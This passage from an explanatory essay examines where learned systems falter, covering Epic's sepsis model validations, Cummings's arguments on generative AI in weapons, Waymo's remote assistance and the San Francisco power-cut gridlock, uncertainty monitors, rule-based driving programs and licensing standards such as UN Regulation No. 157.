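Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment improves a patient's chances of survival. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that estimated each patient's risk of developing sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

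*Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that a sepsis prediction model caught 33% of cases, and only 12% of its alarms were correct. Its AUC was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in other external tests.

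One possible reason is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a prescription can predict sepsis without giving the doctors new information. It is like the brake light in the driving example. Its meaning also depends on each hospital's prescribing habits. A prescription is weaker evidence of sepsis in a hospital that gives antibiotics to anyone with a fever than in one that waits for a test result.

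Epic released a revised model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient visits in four health systems:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
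| Alarm threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

The revised model did better than the original at all four, and the original's AUC there ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The revised model also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But it still produced many false alarms. Of every 1,000 Michigan patients in the analysis, about 41 had sepsis. At the threshold of 14, the model would flag 25 of those 41, along with about 163 patients who did not have sepsis.

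If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Each hospital had adjusted its own copy of the model, so the scores came from slightly different models, and this result doesn't necessarily show that the same score means different things in different places. The differences in AUC also have another plausible explanation. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large specialist hospitals, where more of the sepsis began after admission, and such cases are harder to predict.

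Hospital practice affects the data more directly in two other ways. The model is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so its coverage depends on how fast a hospital can run one. At Michigan, the researchers had to leave out 30% of the sepsis cases for this reason, compared with 10% at Emory. The study also counted a case as sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so an alarm could appear correct because it had led a doctor to order both. The rate of recorded sepsis didn't change after the new model arrived, which suggests this effect was small.

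*Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, also says that differences in patients, practice and data quality limit how well such models transfer between hospitals. Adjusting the models locally is an obvious remedy, but Wong and colleagues could not measure how much this helped, because all four health systems had done it. They also didn't test how well doctors would do in an unfamiliar hospital. A new doctor also has to learn local habits, but can ask a colleague why a patient is on antibiotics.

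### Cummings on weapons

Military decisions can be both urgent and ambiguous, and an enemy may deliberately make the evidence misleading. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), Cummings argued that governments should ban generative AI from controlling, directing or guiding any weapon, even under remote human supervision. Her argument has four main parts:

- **Drones lack the higher levels of reasoning.** In her SRKE scheme, today's drones are reliable at skills and rules but not at knowledge or expertise. In 2023 a Russian jet dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rule for protecting itself, and the communication delay prevented its remote operators from stepping in.
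- **Choosing a target may require expertise.** During the 1991 Gulf War, a sign in English identified an Iraqi plant as a baby milk factory. The United States called the sign a ruse, said that the plant made biological weapons, and bombed it. People still dispute whether it was a legitimate target.
- **Generative AI adds uncertainty.** It sometimes makes things up, and nobody can predict when. Cummings cites rates of 33% to 79% for OpenAI's latest models at the time.
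- **Supervision would not be enough.** Operators who receive a lot of false information under time pressure tend to accept whatever the system recommends.

Cummings would lift the ban once developers could reliably predict these errors and had physical test ranges. She also states the main objection to her proposal, that learned systems can't mature without exposure to the real world. In her view, generative AI is too unreliable to use in weapons without close supervision, and combat often leaves no time for it.

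In her next paper, *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, Cummings (2026) puts more weight on testing. She still calls generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons, but says that the risks of AI-enabled weapons call for rigorous governance and testing "rather than outright bans" because AI has so many civilian uses. The two positions are closer than they sound, since the ban she called for earlier was conditional and she asks for test ranges in both papers. But under a ban, a government could not field such a weapon until the science of predicting errors had advanced, whereas under strict testing it could field one that passed.

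Some of the evidence in the 2025 paper is already dated. Much of it concerns GPT-4, which succeeded in only about 12% of planning attempts in one study the paper cites. Later models have done far better on the untimed games of ARC-AGI-3, but those games have no enemy, so the results don't resolve the paper's concern about combat.

### How far the analogy with cars holds

Cummings relies heavily on evidence from driverless cars because there are no public data on generative AI in weapons. The analogy works well for how these systems fail. A vision system that detects a non-existent object on a road could also detect a non-existent tank, and software in cars and weapons alike may encounter situations its developers didn't foresee. Deception makes the problem worse for weapons, since an enemy can look for inputs that cause mistakes and use them repeatedly.

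The analogy is weaker for generative AI. Cummings writes that self-driving cars do not yet use it, so most of the crashes she cites are evidence about other kinds of software. Waymo has since described a vision-language model as part of its system, but its published crash figures don't show what difference that component makes.

Waymo's low rate of injury crashes could support the case for autonomous weapons that also work in restricted areas with remote help. But Waymo needed millions of miles of ordinary trips to establish that rate. Armed forces have no comparable supply of routine attacks to count, and after an attack it may be impossible to find out who the victims were. A car can also usually reduce the danger by stopping, while holding fire is often safe for a weapon but not when a missile is approaching a ship.

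Cummings quotes two opponents, Elbaum and Panter, who wrote in Foreign Affairs in 2024 that human control of such weapons "is often more nominal than real". Both sides agree that people can't properly supervise very fast engagements. Cummings concludes that generative AI should not be used in them, while Elbaum and Panter conclude that AI should operate without excessive human intervention once fighting starts.

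Older weapons partly support their view. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, notes that the US military has already deployed munitions that can complete an attack on their own after a person fires them. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper, replies that engineers could trace why those systems acted as they did, even after tragic accidents. But nobody, it argues, can reliably predict what a learned system will do outside its training conditions. ARI is particularly concerned about proposals to extend autonomous targeting from tightly limited air defence to ground and urban operations.

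Distinguishing between tasks seems more useful than giving a general verdict on AI in weapons. Intercepting a missile over open sea resembles a drone race, since the target is distinctive and the goal is clear. Deciding whether a factory makes milk or biological weapons is much more ambiguous than reading a sepsis score, and a faster computer would not help. Even the missile case depends on the area staying free of airliners and friendly aircraft. If civilian traffic returned, a system that had been safe there could become dangerous, even with the same software and speed.

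### Speed, meaning and range

The four fields partly support the idea that learned control succeeds in fast, well-defined tasks and fails when meaning shifts. Drone racing strongly supports the claim about fast, well-defined tasks. The claim about shifting meaning is too simple, because Epic's revised model lost accuracy in some of the four hospitals but remained useful in all of them. Weapons provide no outcomes to count, so they show where the idea might matter but don't test it.

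Weather forecasting doesn't fit the idea neatly. The model in the withheld-cyclone experiment had a well-defined task, and the laws that govern storms had not changed, yet it failed because its training data left out the strongest cyclones. A model therefore needs both a clear task and training data that cover the range of conditions, or at least include similar cases from elsewhere.

This partly supports Cummings's claim about fast-growing uncertainty. The racing results show that speed is not a major obstacle when the uncertainty stays small. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, similarly argues that autonomous systems work best when they face little uncertainty about their environment.

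Comparing whole fields is a crude test, because a hospital differs from a racetrack in far more than speed and meaning. The best comparison is within drone racing, where the Delft drone beat champions at around 100 km/h but crashed when the course contained slower drones that it could not detect. Researchers could extend this comparison by flying one drone at several speeds, first on a fixed course and then on one where a marker changes which gate comes next. If meaning is the main difficulty, adding the marker should cause more failures than raising the speed.

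## How autonomous systems are designed and licensed around the limit

A driverless taxi company can't control traffic on a public road the way drone race organisers can keep slower drones off a course, but it can choose which roads its cars use, program them to stop when in doubt, and keep a person available to help. These safeguards don't require the software to reason as well as a human driver, but most of them require it to recognise when its own reasoning isn't good enough, which can itself take a good understanding of context.

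### Limits on where the car drives

Declaring an operational design domain limits what a developer has to prove. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains why for safety-critical systems in general. Developers often present a safety case, which sets out evidence that their safeguards keep the risk tolerable in the environments they anticipate. This argument holds only while the system operates in similar environments.

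Waymo's low rate of injury crashes is the best evidence that a restricted service can be safe, although outsiders can't tell how much the restrictions lower that rate.

A limit is easy to enforce when the car can measure it. To stay inside a city, the car only has to compare its position with a map. "No active roadworks" is much harder to enforce, because the car has to work out whether some cones and a parked truck mean that a lane is closed. The restriction is mainly needed by cars that can't do this reliably, and those cars may not notice that they have left their domain. Three of Waymo's closed-lane incidents happened after the company had narrowed its conditions for freeway driving.

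Even a good detector misses some cases. If cars in a fleet unexpectedly leave their approved domain 1,000 times a week and detect this 99% of the time, they keep driving in unapproved conditions ten times a week. Outside information such as flood warnings and construction schedules can reduce that number, but it doesn't cover debris that fell onto the road a minute ago.

### Stopping when in doubt

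Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that automated vehicles generally stop and ask for remote help when they cannot determine what to do. Stopping is usually a sensible minimal-risk condition for one car on a quiet street, since other drivers can go around it.

Stopping as a precaution works much less well when many cars stop for the same reason. Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless cars, and each stops unexpectedly once in 1,000 hours. If the causes are unrelated, about one car stops every hour. But a power cut that stops one car in ten would leave 100 cars stalled at once. Testing the cars one at a time would not reveal this problem.

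After the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, the head of the city's emergency department, Mary Ellen Carroll, testified that police had helped move Waymo cars at four or more junctions. One of her staff spent nearly an hour on hold to the company, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. Waymo lets emergency workers disengage the driving system and move a car themselves. The company said it added this feature at their request and did not want it to become the usual solution.

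Stalled Waymo cars contributed to gridlock again during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Later that month, Pho (2026) reported in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* on proposed federal standards to keep driverless taxis from blocking emergency services.

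Pulling over obstructs less traffic than stopping in the lane, but it requires more understanding. The car has to find a suitable space and determine that moving is safe. Cruise's taxi got the second judgment wrong in 2023, when it dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

### Who decides during remote assistance

Companies use remote assistance to supply some of the judgment that their software lacks. Waymo explained its arrangement in a letter of February 2026, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published along with those of other companies:

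1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request. It may do so even when it could confidently proceed.
2. Software assigns the request to an available agent with training for that type of question.
3. The agent answers the question or suggests a path.
4. The car checks the suggestion against current conditions and decides whether to follow it.
5. The agent returns to the pool and waits for a request from any car.

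The car keeps driving itself throughout, and Waymo claims the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. Agents don't watch the cars continuously. A more senior team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing. That team can also prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but Waymo had used this function only in training.

Tesla gives its remote staff more control. They can change a car's path and, as a last resort, drive it themselves at up to 10 mph.

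Waymo (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. This ratio doesn't show how often the cars need help. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer 8,400 an hour. The fleet was covering four million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour on average, so they could in principle help once every three miles driven.

Only the companies know how often their staff intervene. All seven companies in Senator Edward J. Markey's inquiry refused to disclose the rate, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo called its figures trade secrets. It also argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its software drives, since the cars settle most requests themselves. A regulator could avoid this objection by asking how many times human advice changed what a car did.

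### Delay and bad advice

The inquiry also covered how long messages take to travel between car and staff. Waymo reported a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines, where about half its agents work. May Mobility reported a typical delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500 milliseconds. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance.

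The time a person needs to understand the scene matters more. Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. At 30 mph, a car travels 3.4 m in 250 milliseconds but 67 m in five seconds. Waymo accepts that remote staff can't help avoid an imminent collision, so they are useful mainly when the car can safely wait.

A car that stops and waits for remote help can still get a wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the agent was not the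 only person to make this mistake.

Every company in the inquiry claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. The senator's office sees the Austin incident as a reason to doubt this. The claim also has a logical problem, because a car that knew enough to reject the wrong answer would not have needed to ask. Designers can reduce the danger by treating the two mistakes, proceeding wrongly and waiting unnecessarily, differently. If a car suspects that a stop arm is out, it could require much stronger evidence to proceed than to keep waiting, since an unnecessary wait usually causes only a delay.

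### When every car asks at once

A shared pool of agents is efficient as long as requests arrive independently. With 70 agents and 30 seconds per request, the pool can answer 140 requests a minute. If demand rises to 200 a minute, less than one and a half times capacity, the queue grows by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits more than four minutes instead of seconds.

Waymo gave a similar account of the San Francisco power cut. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dead traffic lights that day, but they sometimes requested human confirmation that it was safe. According to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026), these requests came in a spike and caused a backlog. Waymo said it had introduced the checks when its fleet was smaller and was now adapting them. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that the surge in requests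 also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency services.

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives a second cause, a mobile network failure that cut cars off from the company. Most pulled over and parked, but there were 63 reports of cars stopped in junctions. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, argued that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile signal and blamed regulators for requiring a connection.

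These explanations call for different remedies. Extra staff would shorten a queue but would not help a car that has no signal. Fewer confirmation requests would help in both cases, provided the cars can handle the junctions alone. Koopman attributed the disruption to poor operational management rather than faulty software. That seems fair about the backlog itself, but the backlog arose because the software relied on people to confirm its interpretation of a common traffic rule.

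Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes Cummings as saying the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup for catastrophic failures. Koopman wanted regulators to demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake would be harder for the cars than the power cut, because it could damage roads and mobile networks while the city needed clear streets.

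### A supervisor in the car

A person on board avoids the transmission delay and can see the whole scene, but has to keep paying attention to a machine that seldom needs help. Cummings noted in 2014 that people find it very difficult to stay focused for more than 20 to 30 minutes. The operator in Uber's fatal Tempe crash was an extreme example of inattention.

An inattentive supervisor needs time to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control at 70 mph when nothing was urgent. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds. At that speed, a car travels about 60 m in 2 seconds and 800 m in 26. These times don't apply directly to emergencies, when people react faster. But after putting both hands on the wheel, the driver still has to work out what is happening, and even a quick takeover can be followed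 by the wrong manoeuvre.

Two aircraft accidents that Cummings describes show how much the outcome can depend on the pilots. In 2009, ice caused the sensors of Air France Flight 447 to give false readings, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of the plane. Cummings attributes this to the pilots lacking the knowledge or expertise to deal with the uncertainty. Earlier that year, US Airways Flight 1549 lost both engines, and its captain decided to land on the Hudson River instead of trying to reach an airport. The plane's computers trimmed it and calculated the best gliding speed, which a pilot would have found hard to maintain by hand.

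The second case is good evidence for combining human judgment with automatic control, but the captain was already at work in the cockpit and had long experience. A supervisor who only watches a car drive itself gets little practice in the situations where the car will need help. Better automation can make this worse, because the supervisor's attention and skill decline as failures become rarer.

### Monitors that estimate doubt

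A runtime monitor is software that checks another component while it is working. Some monitors estimate how uncertain a prediction is, and others measure how far an input differs from the training examples. One common method, a deep ensemble, works like this:

1. Engineers train several networks, say five, on the same task. Each starts from different random weights.
2. On the road, all five receive the same camera images and estimate the probability that the lane ahead is closed.
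3. The monitor calculates the average of the five estimates and how widely they spread around it.
4. If the spread exceeds a threshold that engineers chose in testing, the car slows down, asks for help or stops.

Suppose the five estimates are 10%, 15%, 35%, 60% and 80%. Their average is 40%, with a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, which is a large enough spread for the monitor to raise an alarm. The method works because training data determine the networks' estimates in familiar scenes but not in unfamiliar ones, where the estimates can differ.

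The monitor fails when all the networks make the same mistake. If the training recordings contain almost no lanes closed by widely spaced cones, all five networks may learn to treat a gap between cones as open road. They might then all estimate a 2% chance of a closure, so the monitor would report almost no uncertainty. Alpamayo-R1 showed a similar weakness in its stress test, where its descriptions were worded just as confidently when researchers badly corrupted the images.

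Lowering the threshold catches more failures but produces more false alarms. If Waymo's cars average 20 mph, the four million miles they drive each week take 200,000 hours, or 720 million seconds. A monitor that checks once a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks would produce 720 false alarms a week, which remote staff could easily handle. A monitor that raises one every 10,000 checks would produce 72,000 a week.

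A car also needs to respond well once it has detected uncertainty. The taxi in Austin registered uncertainty about the school bus, stopped, and sent the right query, but still drove past the stop arms. Another Waymo car detected that floodwater might be too deep but drove into it. A more sensitive monitor would not have helped in either case.

### One decision by explicit rules

Hybrid systems combine learned components with explicit rules or logic, an approach often called neuro-symbolic AI. *AUTO-DISCERN* (Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2021) uses neural networks to describe the scene and a program with 35 commonsense rules to make the driving decision. The rules apply by default but allow exceptions. For example, a program using such rules would conclude that a bird can fly, but withdraw that conclusion if it received information that the bird was a penguin.

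In one of their examples, a car has to merge into the lane on its left. The program reaches a decision as follows:

1. It receives a list of facts about the scene, such as the car's speed and lane and the positions of other objects.
2. The navigation system supplies the intention to merge left.
3. A default rule makes changing lanes a candidate action whenever the car has this intention.
4. An exception rules out the lane change if the left lane is not clear. Another rule then tells the car to brake.
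5. If the program finds no evidence of an obstacle within the stopping distance, it treats the lane as clear and selects the lane change.

The program can print the chain of rules behind its decision. Unlike the explanations of a vision-language-action model, this chain really does determine the action. But step 5 contains a weakness, because the program treats a lack of evidence that the lane is occupied as proof that it is clear:

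| Left lane | Facts the program receives | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Car alongside | Car alongside | Brake |
| Empty | No obstacle | Change lane |
| Motorcycle that the vision network missed | No obstacle | Change lane, into the motorcycle |

The third decision has the same justification as the second. Kothawade and colleagues claim that the system will never make a wrong decision, but they acknowledge that this depends on its rules and inputs being correct. A designer could require positive evidence that the sensors had a clear view of the whole lane, which would make the car safer but more hesitant.

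Rules can also correct some errors in perception. If a network reads a 35 mph sign as 85 mph, the program compares the result with a reasonable speed for the surroundings and uses the lower figure. This is a simple form of top-down reasoning. If the reasonable speed in a city is 40 mph, the check would catch the 85 mph reading but not a 25 mph sign misread as 35 mph.

The researchers tested the program on road scenes that people had labelled by hand, so their results don't include the mistakes of a real vision system. On a laptop-class processor, a decision on a city scene took about 0.4 seconds on average and 0.87 seconds at worst. The researchers had allowed half a second, so the slowest decisions came too late even for a car that takes only one picture a second.

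### Whether hybrids supply judgment

*Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026), written for the New Lines Institute, a Washington think tank, makes the policy case for hybrids. Carchidi proposes that the US government coordinate $1.5 billion of research on safety-critical neuro-symbolic AI over five years. He argues that complex learned models provide no performance guarantees. By his definition, a guarantee requires accuracy and consistency, so the same input should always produce the same output. He also argues that benchmark scores keep rising without a matching improvement in reliability outside the laboratory.

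Cummings agrees with much of this diagnosis, and Carchidi cites her to support it. But in 2021 she argued that hybrids would fail as well. In her 2014 article, she wrote that rule-based optimisation programs are brittle because they consider only the variables their designers identified in advance, and that reasoning applies here.

AUTO-DISCERN's rules illustrate her point. One default is to change lanes when behind a slow vehicle, unless the other lanes are blocked. In a traffic break, this rule would favour overtaking the patrol car. A programmer can easily add an exception for police cars with flashing lights, but somebody first has to realise it is needed. The program cannot work out from the officers' purpose that its default no longer makes sense.

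Carchidi and Cummings partly address different questions. Carchidi wants predictable performance, so he takes no position on whether a safe system must be able to reason. Cummings asks what will provide judgment in situations the rules don't cover.

Waymo's two school-bus failures show when a fixed rule can help. In the fault behind the 2025 recall, the software detected the bus but let an inference about the driver's wishes override the stop arm. A rule that nothing may override an extended stop arm could have prevented this. In the Austin incident in January, the car received false information that the signals were off, so the same rule would not have been triggered. Hybrids therefore look most promising where recognition is reliable and the correct action is well established, and much less so where the scene is hard to interpret.

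### Readiness levels

The US Department of Defense rates how mature a technology is on a nine-step scale of technology readiness levels. Levels 1 to 3 cover basic research and proof of concept, levels 4 to 6 cover testing in increasingly realistic environments, and levels 7 to 9 run from a prototype in operational conditions to actual use. According to Carchidi, Cummings argues that generative AI largely skipped the middle levels. Military drones went through 30 years of sustained research and development, while companies released generative AI to the public without a comparable period to learn from early failures.

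This is a good argument against putting a chatbot straight into a weapon, but it is less persuasive against Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009 and spent years testing with people behind the wheel. The scale also describes where developers have tested a system and has no level for understanding context, so a car could reach level 9 by working well on streets where nothing unusual happens.

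A single level can also become outdated. Waymo's school-bus fault appeared in an August 2025 software release, after its cars had carried passengers for years. A fleet that is ready in Phoenix may not be ready for snow. A useful rating would therefore have to specify a software version and an operational design domain.

Carchidi suggests a separate scale, Autonomy Readiness Levels, for systems that must act across a changing range of circumstances. This scale comes closer to measuring contextual competence, but he asks only that a working group decide whether it is warranted yet.

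### What a licence tests

The National Academies treat safety as tolerable risk, where risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. Society must decide what level of risk is acceptable, and developers must then show that their system stays below it. In commercial aviation the level is extremely low. The risk for jet aircraft in 2022 was equivalent to flying every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

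For a driverless car, a safety case of this kind could include evidence about closed lanes and hidden police officers. But the developer chooses most of the hazards to analyse, so both the software and the safety case may omit a situation the developer did not foresee. The report is a research agenda and does not set a minimum standard for how well a system must handle context.

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the Public Utilities Commission issue the permits. After the power cut, the DMV said it was drafting rules to hold remote drivers to high standards of safety and responsiveness. The state's April 2026 rules accompany a 2024 law, AB 1777, which lets police issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The law also lets emergency officials direct a fleet to leave or avoid an area.

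These powers should reduce the harm when a car misreads its context, but they don't test for such failures in advance. California comes closest to such a test by requiring Waymo to supply evidence about roadworks and emergency vehicles before the DMV reviews the company's freeway ban. The DMV imposed that condition only after the cars had repeatedly failed.

European countries and Japan apply UN Regulation No. 157 to automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on motorways while a person stays ready to take over. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to do so, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre. Many of the people in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took over within ten seconds, but the slowest took longer.

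The regulation also contains an exact test for a slower car that cuts in ahead. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision, when the other car enters the lane, is greater than

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed. The first term is the time allowance for braking at 6 m/s², and the second allows for a short delay. If the other car is 10 m/s slower, the threshold is about 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 m. The duty applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

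The cut-in formula measures only reaction, so a system can pass this test by responding quickly to movement it can already see. It doesn't have to anticipate the cut-in, as a driver might after noticing that the other lane is blocked further on. The regulation also requires authorities to assess the manufacturer's safety analysis, which may cover such situations.

Regulators could test contextual competence more directly with pairs of scenes that look almost alike but call for different actions. One pair might show the same school bus, with its stop arm extended in one scene and folded away in the other. Another might show cones closing a lane and cones stacked beside it. A car that stopped for everything would fail one scene in each pair, and a car that relied on a scene's general appearance would probably fail too. If regulators drew 300 pairs at random from a large secret collection and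 the car passed them all, they could be 95% confident that the car would fail fewer than about 1% of the pairs in that collection. They would learn much less about how it handles situations they had not thought to include.
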